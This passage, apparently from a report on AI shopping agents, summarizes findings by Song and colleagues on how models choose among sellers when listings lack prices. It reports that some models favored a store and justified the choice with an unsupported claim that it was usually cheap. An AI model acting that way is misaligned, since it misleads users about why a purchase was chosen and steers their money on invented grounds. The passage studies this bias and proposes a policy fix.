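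Criteria also fail when sellers leave out the facts needed to apply them. When a request set a price limit and a listing gave no price, some of the models Song and colleagues tested justified picking a favored store with the claim that it was usually cheap. Adding the same price to both listings lowered the favored store's share of picks by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Telling the models that a store's web address had nothing to do with its prices made almost no difference. Requiring hotels to publish their full price, including tax, in a form agents can read would probably do more than such instructions.
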